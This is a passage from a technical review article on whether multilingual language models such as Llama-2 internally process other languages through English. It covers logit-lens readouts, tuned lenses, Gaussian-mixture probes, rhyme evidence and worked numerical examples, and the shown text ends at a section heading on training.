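# Do language models work in English when they write other languages? Evidence from their internal states, their style and their rhymes

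## What it would mean for a model to work in English

Large language models sometimes write German verse whose line endings do not rhyme in German but would rhyme in English translation, such as *Licht* and *Nacht* (light and night). This observation comes from scattered examples rather than a count, but it raises the question of whether a model writing German works in English internally.

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, usually most of it English, yet it can write usable prose in dozens of other languages. On one popular account, it works in English and then translates the result. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2023 news article's claim that the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian".

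Researchers disagree about what it means for a model to work in English. Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and concluded that its internal common language consists of concepts, which lean toward English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) counts the same study as evidence for an internal space that belongs to no language. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites both papers as confirmation that models reason in English-based internal spaces, and calls this "English-thinking". The same set of experiments has therefore been used to support three different claims, and distinguishing them requires some technical background.

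### From text to vectors and back

Before a language model receives text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary (32,000 for Llama-2). Common words get their own token and rarer words are split into several, which puts smaller languages at a disadvantage. Only 43% of the German words and 13% of the Russian words that Wendler and colleagues used in their tests were single tokens.

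For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 or 80 of them in those two models. Each layer reads the vectors at its own position and at all earlier positions, computes an update and adds it:

$$v_{t,n} = v_{t,n-1} + g_n(v_{1,n-1}, \dots, v_{t,n-1})$$

Here $v_{t,n}$ is the vector for token number $t$ after layer $n$, and $g_n$ is whatever layer $n$ computes. Each layer adds to the existing vector, so the vector is a running record at its position. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, call it the residual stream.

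The model multiplies the vector from its last layer by the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a further step turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A token scores high when its row points in roughly the same direction as the vector, so the scores reflect only part of what the vector holds. In earlier layers, information about the task or about which language to write in can lie in directions that barely affect any token's score but still influence later layers.

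German text enters the model as tokens at the bottom layer and leaves as tokens at the top, and the layers near either end may well work in German whatever happens between them. The dispute is about the middle layers. The numbers in their vectors have no language label, so researchers need a probe, a method that assigns a language to a vector. They call the assigned language the latent language. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, treat it as an estimate because nobody observes an internal language directly.

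### Four hypotheses and one German adjective

Suppose a model is given the German prompt *Das Gegenteil von „klein“ ist „* (the opposite of "small" is "). The right continuation is *groß* ("big"). What happens inside the model between the prompt and that answer?

Under the *English pivot* hypothesis, a model first forms its answer in English and then translates it. If asked in German for the opposite of *klein*, its early layers turn *klein* into *small*, its middle layers find the opposite much as they would for an English prompt, and its late layers translate the resulting *big* into *groß*. Because this hypothesis is about English words rather than just meanings, it has additional consequences. German *klein* covers both *small* and *short*, while *groß* covers *big*, *large* and *tall*. A model that passes through English would have to choose one of these English words, even though the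 German answer doesn't require that choice. Its middle-layer vector should also give access to other properties of the English word, such as its spelling and sound.

In an *English-biased concept space*, the middle vector represents large size for German, French and English prompts alike, but its direction is closer to the unembedding row for *big* than to the one for *groß*. The model needs no translation step, yet applying the unembedding at that depth would still rank *big* above *groß*, just as it would under a pivot. Wendler and colleagues reached this view of Llama-2 and attributed the bias to the model's overwhelming exposure to English in training. On their account, English may still count as a pivot, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

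A *language-neutral concept space* would favour no language at all. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the idea as a sum:

$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$$

The vector for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ has one part for the concept and another for the language. The two parts are at right angles, so either can change without affecting the other. For the German prompt, one part would encode large size and the other would encode that the answer should be in German. Only the late layers would combine them into *groß*. Replacing the German part with a French one should change the answer to *grand*. Scores in the middle layers should not consistently favor *big*. They might be spread over words from several languages, or no word might fit well.

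Probably no trained network is completely neutral among languages. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English and one other language with matched models trained on English alone. Across 32 comparisons, the bilingual models placed English concepts differently from the English-only models, and this difference was larger than the difference between separate English-only training runs. Sharing a space among languages therefore does not make it neutral, and other languages can influence how a model represents English, as well as the reverse.

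The remaining possibility is *largely separate processing* for each language. The model would get from *klein* to *groß* through German associations, without using an English word or a shared concept. Schut and colleagues list a version of this, a space that depends on the language of the input. If it were right, *groß* should be the first legible candidate in the middle layers, and a vector copied in from an English prompt should be of little use for processing German. The strict form of the hypothesis already looks doubtful. Dumas and colleagues point out that instruction and safety training on English data alone carries over to other languages, which would be odd if the languages had nothing in common inside the model. The model may still process some words or tasks separately in each language.

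| Hypothesis | Readouts of the middle layers | Interventions on the vectors | Style of the German output | Rhyme in German verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English pivot | *big* appears first and gives way to *groß* late | Replacing the English word changes the German answer to match; directions taken from English text work well on German output | English idiom and word order show through | Words chosen for their English sound, so a surplus of pairs like *Licht* and *Nacht* |
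| English-biased concept space | *big* outranks *groß*, but much of the vector concerns no particular word | Concept and language can change separately; English directions have some advantage | A lean toward meanings that English has a word for, with weaker traces in grammar | No surplus, unless English sound comes along with the concept |
| Language-neutral concept space | No standing preference for any language | Concept and language can change separately, and no source language has an advantage | No English traces that originate in the middle layers | German sound decides, and failures follow no English pattern |
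| Largely separate processing | *groß* leads as soon as anything is legible | Vectors from other languages do little, or disrupt the output | German without English traces, perhaps clumsy where German data are thin | German sound decides, with more failures where German verse is scarce |

Neighbouring rows of the table are hard to tell apart by any one method. A readout that shows *big* fits the pivot and the biased concept space equally well. Interventions have a blind spot of their own, which shows in a test that Dumas and colleagues designed. Take the vectors for one concept from prompts in $k$ different languages and average them. If the sum above holds, the result is

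$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept survives intact while the language parts blur together. If concept and language are entangled, the average is a muddle of several language-bound meanings, and the model should translate it badly. A good result would speak against entanglement. It would leave open whether the surviving concept sits closer to English, because a bias common to all the vectors survives averaging too.

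Rhyme is useful evidence because it depends on words rather than concepts. *Light* and *night* rhyme in English, but *Licht* and *Nacht* do not rhyme in German, so a model that plans its line endings as concepts has no reason to pair them there. A surplus of English-only rhyme pairs (words that fail to rhyme in their own language although their English equivalents rhyme) would therefore favour the pivot over either kind of concept space, which middle-layer scores alone cannot do. A few such pairs would not be enough, because these models find German rhyme hard anyway. Klumpp, in *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry*, had models translate Shakespeare's 154 sonnets into German and found that they did worse than professional translators, particularly in reproducing the rhyme scheme. A model could also learn to pair *Licht* and *Nacht* from clumsy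 German versions of English songs in its training text. The column on style has the same weakness, since much of what people publish in German is itself translated from English.

A model does not have to fit a single row. It could handle nouns in one way and articles in another, or work differently depending on the task.

### Why a pivot is plausible

The first reason to expect a pivot is the training data. According to Wendler and colleagues, English made up 89.70% of the two trillion tokens used to train Llama-2 and German 0.17%, or about 530 English tokens for every German one. The German share still comes to 3.4 billion tokens, which is enough to learn the grammar and a large vocabulary, but it is little text from which to learn everything else the model can do in German, from chemistry to tax law. A model that could use what it learned from English to answer German questions would not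 have to learn the same things twice.

People have deliberately used English as an intermediate step. Wendler and colleagues cite several studies in which models did better on prompts in other languages when someone translated the prompts into English or told the model to reason in English. Whether models learn to do this in training without being instructed to is a separate question.

If the detour comes from the training data, it isn't specific to English, and a model trained mainly on Chinese should lean toward Chinese. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier research this way. It cites, among other results, a 2024 finding by Alabi and colleagues that models adapted to a new language kept forming their predictions in the base model's language until the final layers.

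However, the argument from data doesn't show that a model works in English words. When German text is scarce, a model benefits from sharing what it learns across languages, but a concept space biased towards English would allow this just as well.

Designers of machine translation systems faced this choice long before language models existed. A system that translates directly among ten languages needs 90 translators, one for each ordered pair. Translating through an intermediate representation cuts this to ten components that lead into it and ten that lead out. English is an easy choice for the intermediate, but any distinction it doesn't mark is lost. The German familiar *du* and polite *Sie* both become *you*, which leaves the French component without the information it needs to choose between *tu* and *vous*. The alternative was an *interlingua*, a representation of meaning that belongs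 to no language and can keep such distinctions, but somebody had to design it to cover every meaning that any of the languages might express.

Dumas and colleagues make a similar count for the inside of a model. A model with language-neutral concepts needs one decoding circuit per output language, while a model whose concepts are tied to their languages needs a translation circuit for every pair of input and output languages. Needing fewer parts is an advantage of the neutral arrangement, as it was of the interlingua, and here training shapes the notation, so nobody has to design it. But training rewards good prediction, not neutrality, so an interlingua learned from mostly English text could easily be slanted towards English.

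### Hidden computation and written-out reasoning

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, and some write it in English even when the question is in another language. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) distinguishes this explicit reasoning from latent reasoning, the computation in a model's hidden representations.

A model's written reasoning is easy to inspect and fairly easy to redirect. In the experiments of *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), the model wrote its reasoning between special markers, by default in English when the prompt was in English. To change the language, the experimenters put a translation of "Okay, the user is asking" right after the opening marker, and the model continued in the language of the translation.

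The four hypotheses concern the hidden kind of working in English, which would take place in the model's vectors. We can't infer it from the language of the model's written reasoning, or infer that language from the vectors. Given the question about *klein*, a reasoning model might write in English that the opposite of *small* is *big* and that the German for this is *groß*. It would then be literally translating from English, in text anyone can read. But the model produces each of those English words by a pass through all its layers, and we can't tell from the text whether the middle layers held an English word or a concept no closer to English than to any other language. A model could also write its reasoning in faultless German while its middle vectors were closer to English at every token. If it answers *groß* at once, without written reasoning, any English involved has to be in the vectors.

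## Reading the language of the middle layers

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the last layer's output vector. But the vectors have the same number of entries at every layer, so a researcher can multiply an earlier one by the same matrix and see which tokens score highest. This technique is called the logit lens (a logit is a token's raw score, before conversion into a probability), and much of the evidence that models work in English comes from it.

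### The logit lens step by step

Take a prompt of $t$ tokens and a model with $N$ layers. The researcher runs the model on the prompt and saves $v_{t,n}$, the vector at the last token after layer $n$. The next step is to treat this vector as if it had come from layer $N$: rescale it the way the model rescales its final vector, multiply it by each row of $U$, and turn the scores into probabilities. For a token $w$ with row $u_w$ this gives

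$$P_n(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot \hat v_{t,n})}{\sum_{w'} \exp(u_{w'} \cdot \hat v_{t,n})}$$

where $\hat v_{t,n}$ is the rescaled vector and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Repeating this at every layer produces a series of predictions, and the last one is the model's real output.

Training optimizes only the final prediction, so the earlier ones need not make sense. They often do because each layer only adds to the vector, so the logit lens shows what the model would predict if every layer after $n$ added nothing. In the lowest layers the predictions are usually close to noise, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM and GPT Neo.

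A list of likely tokens still has to become a statement about language. Tokens have no language labels, and a short one like *an* is common in English, French and German alike. Wendler and colleagues avoided the problem by writing prompts with one obvious next word, whose translations they knew in advance. If $w_\ell$ is the right answer in language $\ell$, the probability of that language at layer $n$ is

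$$P_n(\ell) = \sum_{s \in \mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)} P_n(s)$$

$\mathrm{Start}(w_\ell)$ is the set of all tokens that could begin the word, with or without a space in front. For *flower*, it includes *f*, *fl* and *flow* as well as the whole word. For the Chinese equivalent, 花, it includes the character's own token and the token for the first byte of its encoding. The probabilities of the languages don't have to add up to one, since a layer may assign probability to tokens that begin none of the candidate words.

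The researchers discarded words whose translations could begin with the same token in both languages, because the sum would not distinguish the languages in those cases. French *photographier* and English *photograph*, for example, both start with the token *photo*.

### Llama-2 and the flower

A 2024 study of Llama-2 by Wendler and colleagues started this line of research. They tested all three sizes of the model, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, but later studies still use the 2024 study's prompts and its way of counting.

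The researchers used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt listed four words with their translations, then a fifth word and an opening quotation mark, after which the model had to supply the translation. The repetition task used the same layout but repeated each word instead of translating it, so the model only had to copy the fifth word. The cloze task gave two solved fill-in-the-blank sentences and a third for the model to solve, such as one about a thing that people give as a gift and find in gardens. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages.

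The cleanest case was Chinese, for which the researchers found 139 words, mostly nouns, that were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and had single-token English translations. They could therefore read both probabilities directly from the output. Translating these words and removing unsuitable items left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these took more than one token, so the researchers had to sum the probabilities of their possible beginnings.

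One translation prompt lists *vertu*, *siège*, *neige* and *montagne* (virtue, seat, snow and mountain) with their Chinese equivalents, and ends with *fleur*. The column labels are *Français* and 中文 ("Chinese"), so the prompt contains no English. After the last quotation mark, the smallest Llama-2 should produce 花. Its final layer ranks 花 first, but in the intermediate layers the most likely token at that position is *flower*.

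By that depth the model has evidently got from *fleur* to its meaning, although 花 is not yet the top candidate. The readout does not show the French word, and across the translation tests the probability of the answer in the source language stayed at zero in every layer. Neither the question nor the answer was in English, so the English must come from what the model learned in training.

At all three model sizes, the averages over 353 prompts for translation into Chinese followed the same course, and so did the averages for the Chinese cloze task. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle layer, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly. The Chinese word overtook the English one and rose steeply over the last five layers. English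 also rose first when the answers were in German, French or Russian.

Wendler and colleagues also tried Estonian, the language in the news article's claim about last-moment translation. Only one of their 99 Estonian words was a single token. In translation, the intermediate layers of the smallest Llama-2 again assigned more probability to English, and Estonian overtook it only at the end. The cloze task was too hard for the model, whose probability of success after the last layer was zero. Yet the correct Estonian word was slightly more probable in the middle layers, where the readout was English.

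Mistral-7B, a model from another company, behaved like Llama-2, but not every model does. *Getting More from Less* (2024) applied the same method to Qwen1.5, a family of models it describes as not centred on English, and found no English in the intermediate layers.

The results were less clear for the repetition task. Copying a word requires no translation and hardly any understanding, so a detour through English should be unnecessary. For most languages English still came first, but the input language rose earlier than in the other tasks, and Chinese rose together with English or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model has to understand the prompt to recognise that its task is to copy. They also point to the tokenizer, because the detour looked weaker where the language had tokens of its own. All the Chinese words were single tokens, while most of the German and Russian words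 were not. If the tokenizer does have this effect, part of what the logit lens shows as English depends on how the vocabulary splits words.

### Three phases

The researchers divided the largest model's 80 layers into three phases for translation into Chinese. They used two further measurements, entropy and token energy.

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, it would be about 15 bits. In the early layers it was 14 bits, which corresponds to a choice among some 16,000 equally likely tokens. In the middle layers it fell to one or two bits, which corresponds to a choice among two to four.

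Token energy measures how much of a vector bears on the next token at all. It is the average squared cosine between the vector and the rows of $U$, divided by the same average among the rows themselves:

$$E(v)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w} \cos^2(u_w, v)}{\frac{1}{|V|^2}\sum_{w,w'} \cos^2(u_w, u_{w'})}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A typical token has an energy of about one. A vector at right angles to every token vector would have an energy of zero, and the logit lens would show none of its content. Llama-2 has no such directions, because its token vectors span the whole space. But they are spread unevenly, with a quarter of the principal directions accounting for half of the variation among tokens. This leaves many directions that can carry information while barely changing any token's score.

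| Phase | Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 2 | 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 3 | 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The researchers interpret the first phase as assembling tokens into words and larger units of meaning, without yet predicting the next token. In the second phase, they think, the vector represents a concept. In the third, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and drops whatever it no longer needs to predict the next token.

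They also drew the route on a flat map, treating a token as near a vector if the logit lens, applied to that vector, gave the token a high probability. English tokens formed one cluster and Chinese tokens another. When the model translated German words into Chinese, the paths ran through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

### A lean toward English, or a translation from it?

Wendler and colleagues favoured an explanation based on an English-biased concept space. They rejected a more literal possible reading of the map, in which the model translates *fleur* into *flower* and then "restarts" from the English word, treating it as a new input for the remaining layers, which translate it into 花.

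Their main reason is the token energy. If the model had already arrived at an English output word, its vector should look like an output, as the final vector does. But the energy stayed flat through all thirty layers in which English led, and rose only when Chinese took over. In those thirty layers, most of the vector lay in directions that had little to do with any particular next token. On this account, those directions hold context from the prompt and the information that the answer should be in Chinese.

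A toy example with invented numbers shows how *flower* can rank first even if the model never selected it. Suppose that vectors have only two coordinates. The first measures how Chinese rather than English something is, and the second measures how closely it relates to flowers. Let the row for *flower* be $(-0.6,\ 0.8)$ and the row for 花 be $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. Both have length one, but the English word lies closer to the pure concept, as one might expect after training on far more English text.

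A middle layer that represents only the concept, with the vector $(0,\ 10)$, gives *flower* a score of 8 and 花 a score of 6. Between the two, *flower* gets a probability of 88%. The late layers then turn the vector toward Chinese, to $(8,\ 6)$. Now *flower* scores 0 and 花 scores 10, so 花 gets almost all the probability. The English word was more probable in the middle layer, but the model never selected it or translated from it.

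Wendler and colleagues drew a similar sketch on the surface of a sphere, with a third dimension for everything the logit lens misses. They present it as a conceptual model that is consistent with their measurements but goes somewhat beyond them. Low token energy is evidence against a full restart, but weaker evidence against a milder pivot, because a vector could contain the word *flower* along with a lot of context and still have low energy. Measuring entropy and energy cannot establish whether later layers then use that component as an English word or as a concept.

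The tasks were also narrow. Every prompt had one right answer, usually a noun, and a model may behave differently when it writes sentences of its own.

### Free writing in four languages

Schut and colleagues examined free writing in a paper presented at a 2025 workshop on trust in language models. They used four models trained on different numbers of languages. By the paper's count, Aya-23-35B was trained on 23 languages, Llama-3.1-70B on eight, Mixtral-8x22B on five and Gemma-2-27B on English only.

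The researchers had each model write 720 sentences by continuing short, open-ended prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. The English prompt *She took a*, for example, could continue with *bus* or *walk*. GPT-4o drafted the prompts, and native speakers corrected them.

In one example, Llama-3.1 continued the French opening *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("the boat was sailing gently on the"). It wrote *eau* (water), then a phrase with *lac* (lake), and started a new sentence with *Le soleil* (the sun). The English words for all three nouns appeared in the intermediate layers, but those for the grammatical words *du* (of the) and *le* (the) did not.

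To count such cases, the researchers collected the English words that the logit lens produced for each word the model wrote. GPT-4o then picked the closest match and graded it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). A grade of 4, for a close synonym, was enough for the word to count as routed through English. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand. The shares of words that passed were:

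| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Nouns and verbs often passed in all four models. Prepositions, articles and conjunctions rarely did in Aya and Llama, the models with the lowest totals. Schut and colleagues conclude that these two models make decisions about meaning in internal representations close to English, but process grammatical words in the language of the prompt. They don't claim such a clear split for Gemma and Mixtral. About 70% of all words passed in those models. Nouns and verbs alone would hardly make up that much of ordinary text, so some grammatical words probably passed too.

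The split counts against the strictest form of the pivot hypothesis, in which the model composes an English sentence and then translates it. Such a model would need *the* and *of* as much as *water* and *lake*. The split is expected if the model works with concepts. *Water* has a meaning that survives a change of language, whereas French *du* exists because French combines a preposition with an article, and no single English word corresponds to it. The missing English for *du* may therefore reflect French grammar as much as the model's workings.

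The models' ranking follows the number of training languages at both ends, with Aya lowest and Gemma highest. This doesn't explain why Llama is so far below Mixtral on French and German, since developers trained both models on both languages. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less capacity, but Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and a lower average. The Dutch column is also odd. Only Aya had Dutch among its main training languages, yet Dutch was the language in which Aya produced the most English and Llama produced the least.

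Words with the same spelling in both languages account for some of the matches. Dutch *water* is also English *water*, so a readout of *water* doesn't show which language the word belongs to. Schut and colleagues mark the share of such words in their charts. But one of their examples, *fruit* in a Dutch sentence, is also spelled the same in both languages, so it isn't evidence for English.

In the same Dutch example, the prompt was *Ze telen hun eigen* ("they grow their own"), and *growing* appeared in the intermediate layers several tokens before the model wrote *kweken* ("to grow"). The researchers suggest that the model may plan words ahead in English. But the prompt's verb, *telen*, also means "to grow", so *growing* may instead reflect what the model had just read.

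The test behind these percentages was generous. A word passed if a good English match appeared anywhere among the decoded tokens, even if the match ranked below the word that the model went on to write. In one of the worked examples that the researchers gave GPT-4o, the Dutch *waarop* ("on which") received a 4 because *how* was on the list. The list for another word contained *van*, which is an English word for a vehicle but also one of the most common words in Dutch. The grader also saw only English candidates, so the percentages don't measure how often a German word would have had a French equivalent on its list. They are best treated as estimates of how often an English equivalent can be read somewhere in the model, and the comparison between types of word is more informative than the totals.

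Schut and colleagues nevertheless read their results as evidence against a universal concept space, partly because directions from English text worked best in their steering experiments. They offer two possible explanations for why their findings differ from those of Wendler and colleagues. The earlier study may have captured how a model stores a concept, while theirs may have captured how it uses one when it writes. The difference in tasks may also matter, because a prompt with a single right answer concentrates the probability on one word, while free writing leaves many continuations open.

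### What a decoded English token shows

When *flower* appears in the middle layers as a model translates *fleur* into 花, the vector there is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. The meaning of the answer is available before the Chinese word is. This is evidence against the view that these models process each language largely separately, at least for content words.

Decoding *flower* from a middle layer doesn't show that the later layers use it. Researchers apply the logit lens to a copy of the vector, and the model itself never computes those intermediate probabilities. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore treats its readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of causes. Bayazit and colleagues also found that other probes can assign a different language to the same vector.

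The method's output is also always a token. No token stands for a bare concept, so even a language-neutral concept would appear as a word of some language, and English words have an advantage because so many of them are single tokens. In Mixtral's vocabulary, the Mandarin test words used by Schut and colleagues averaged 3.5 tokens each, and none was a single token, while the English ones averaged 1.3. A single readout of that model could therefore show most of the English test words whole, but none of the Mandarin ones.

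But this can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma has single tokens for 50 of the same 64 Mandarin words, and its share of English routing for Mandarin was still 71%, slightly above Mixtral's 69%. Wendler and colleagues used only Chinese words that were single tokens, and English still led in translation.

Another possibility is that the model settles on English and on the concept separately. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time. When the successful prompt asked for English, the failing run began to produce English once they copied the vector at layers 15 to 16 of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. A vector from an unrelated sentence had the same effect as one from the matching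 sentence. The matching sentence worked better only from layer 17, which means that the copied vector now carried its content too. The content also arrived one layer after the switch to English in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, although the two steps were less distinct in Llama.

Qian and Scherrer call the first signal an English default, but their donor prompts had asked for English. This part of the experiment therefore shows that a model can represent the choice of English separately from content. It is weaker evidence that the model chooses English unprompted. If it does, a decoded *flower* could combine a language-neutral concept with a provisional setting for English, which the late layers replace with Chinese. The readout would be the same under an English pivot or an English-biased concept space.

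## How far the answer depends on the probe and the model

Bayazit and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL tested how much findings about a model's latent language depend on the probe. They applied three probes to the same vectors, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. In the later middle layers, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two probes did, and those two mostly favoured the language of the prompt. The researchers conclude that the choice of probe is part of any claim about a model's latent language.

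### Two alternatives to the logit lens

The logit lens can mislead if a middle layer stores information in different directions from the last one. According to Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Belrose and colleagues found that its top token is often just the token the model has read. Belrose and colleagues' own method, the tuned lens, corrects the vector before decoding it:

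$$\tilde v_{t,n} = A_n v_{t,n} + b_n$$

Each layer $n$ has its own matrix $A_n$ and vector $b_n$. Researchers fit them so that the corrected vector is as close as possible to the final layer's vector, then multiply the corrected vector by the unembedding as before. Bayazit and colleagues fitted their lenses on web text with equal amounts from 27 languages, so English had no advantage in quantity.

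The third probe makes no use of the vocabulary. Shani and Basirat introduced it as a way to compare vectors with each other rather than with tokens. They ran a model on sentences in several languages, saved the vectors at every layer, and computed the mean $\mu_\ell$ and the spread $\Sigma_\ell$ of the vectors for each language $\ell$. Each language then has a bell-shaped cloud, or Gaussian, at each layer. For a new vector $h$, the probability of language $\ell$ depends on how well its cloud accounts for $h$ compared with the others:

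$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal N(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} \mathcal N(h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

This probe is a Gaussian mixture with one component per language, so it does not disadvantage languages with few whole-word tokens. But the label "German" means only that a vector resembles those the model produces when it reads German. A leftover trace of the input language may be enough to produce that label, whatever else the vector contains.

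### One vector, two languages

An example with invented numbers shows how the two probes can give different results and both be correct. Suppose the vectors at some middle layer have two coordinates. The first reflects the language of the surrounding text, and the second measures how closely the vector relates to the idea of large size. The first coordinate averages 1 on German text and −1 on English text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. The second varies with the content in the same way in both languages, so it doesn't help to tell them apart.

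Suppose the unembedding row for *big* is $(0,\ 1)$ and the row for *groß* is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. After a German prompt asking for the opposite of *klein*, the hidden vector is $(1,\ 10)$. The logit lens gives *big* a score of 10 and *groß* a score of 8.6, so *big* gets 80% of the probability between them. The Gaussian mixture favours German by about 3,000 to one, because the vector's first coordinate is exactly at the German average and four standard deviations from the English one.

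The two probes have different boundaries between German and English. The clusters divide where the first coordinate is zero, but *groß* scores higher than *big* only when the first coordinate is more than a third of the second, which is 3.3 here. Any vector between these boundaries is in the German cluster but decodes as English.

The tuned lens can err in the other direction. Suppose the remaining layers multiply the first coordinate by eight, so that German text ends up around 8 and English text around −8. A tuned lens fitted on many such vectors will learn to multiply it by eight too. It turns $(1,\ 10)$ into $(8,\ 10)$, which scores 12.8 for *groß* and 10 for *big*. Now *groß* gets 94%, even though the model hasn't yet done the multiplication at this layer.

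The tuned lens is trained only to match the final layer. The correction it learns is legitimate if later layers merely store the same content in other directions. But if those layers replace an English word with a German one in a predictable way, the correction can make the same replacement, and the English word disappears from the readout. Wendler and colleagues had already raised this concern, and Bayazit and colleagues think it may partly explain their own tuned-lens results.

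An experiment on a real model suggests that this might take little correction. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied Swallow, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Japanese. For 30 pairs of English and Japanese words, they computed the average difference between the vectors at layer 26, where the readout was usually English, and those at layer 40, the last. Adding this one vector at layer 26 made Japanese tokens the top candidates. A tuned lens for Japanese output could learn such a shift as its $b_n$. A lens for 27 languages would need a different shift for each, but $A_n$ could supply it if the layer's vector already contained some information about the output language.

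If the tuned lens decodes a layer into German, German output is therefore predictable from that layer, but the layer itself may not hold a German word.

### What the three probes found

Bayazit and colleagues began with copying, cloze and translation tasks like those of Wendler and colleagues, where the answer in each language is known in advance. They then moved to ordinary text, using exam questions in ten non-English languages and translated sentences in up to 27 languages. For this text, they took vectors from five positions starting at the middle of the prompt. For the two lenses, they decoded short continuations from each layer and used a classifier to identify their language. Longer stretches of text are less ambiguous than single tokens, which is also why *LinguaMap* reassembles whole words before identifying their language.

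Each probe then gives a probability $q(\ell)$ for every candidate language. The researchers used four measures to compare these distributions. The table shows all four for two invented readings of the same German prompt.

| Measure | Definition | Probe A: German 50%, English 30%, Dutch 20% | Probe B: English 60%, German 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum q(\ell)\log_2 q(\ell)$, how mixed the reading is | 1.49 bits | 0.97 bits |
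| Dominance | the largest $q(\ell)$ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Pivot rate | share of prompts whose top language is not the task's | not a pivot | a pivot |
| Agreement | share of cases in which two probes have the same top language | no agreement | no agreement |

The claim that a model "pivots" in this sense is weaker than the English pivot hypothesis, because the pivot can be to any language and doesn't imply that the model translates anything.

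On the exam questions, the logit lens and the Gaussian mixture differed most clearly between half and three quarters of the way through the layers. There, the logit lens gave English a large share, while the Gaussian mixture gave more to the language of the question. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned lens also moved probability to the language of the question and left little for any other. The logit lens produced more English on these open-ended questions than on the translation tasks, where the researchers had counted only the known answers. For some models, the logit lens's continuations were hard to interpret.

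The Gaussian mixture's readings by layer differed from model to model:

| Model | Dominance from the first layer to the last | Where the pivots go |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | falls sharply near the start, recovers in the middle to late layers | English and other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | falls and recovers in the same way | a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | low until a late rise | almost entirely languages other than English |
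| OLMo-2-7B | high in nearly every layer | few confident pivots |

The decoding probes' results generally changed later in the layers. When the mixture's dominance drops, vectors from different languages have become harder to tell apart, which fits a shared space in Llama-2, Aya-23 and Apertus. But in OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English text, the vectors stay in clearly separate language clusters in almost every layer, even though the decoded continuations lean toward English. Of these models, OLMo-2 is closest to the invented example above.

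The Aya-23 results are a reason not to dismiss English as an artifact of the unembedding matrix. The Gaussian mixture doesn't use that matrix, but in some layers it also placed many Aya-23 vectors nearest to English. The Apertus results are harder to interpret. Neither probe detected much English in the late layers, but the mixture sometimes assigned a higher probability to a third language than to the language of the prompt.

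Shani and Basirat had found odd assignments of this kind in their own study of two smaller multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM. In mGPT's middle layers, the probe put 4.8% of Spanish tokens in the English cluster and 18.4% in the Hindi one. mGPT probably doesn't process Spanish through Hindi. They suspect that the Hindi assignments come from peculiarities of the Hindi script, such as its punctuation, or of the training data. A vector's nearest cluster is therefore weak evidence of the model's working language, whichever language it is.

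They also averaged the probability that a language's cluster received from text in the other languages. In the middle layers most languages, including English, scored about 0.1. If nine clusters shared the probability equally, each would get 0.11, so the scores suggest that the languages mix a lot and none dominates. Tokens that fell firmly into another language's cluster were most often punctuation or names. The French nouns in the English cluster included *Club*, *expert* and *dollars*, which look the same in English. This makes it unlikely that these two models generally work through English, but it is only weak evidence about Llama-2, because English was only about 30% of BLOOM's training text and mGPT's included a great deal of Russian as well.

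### During training

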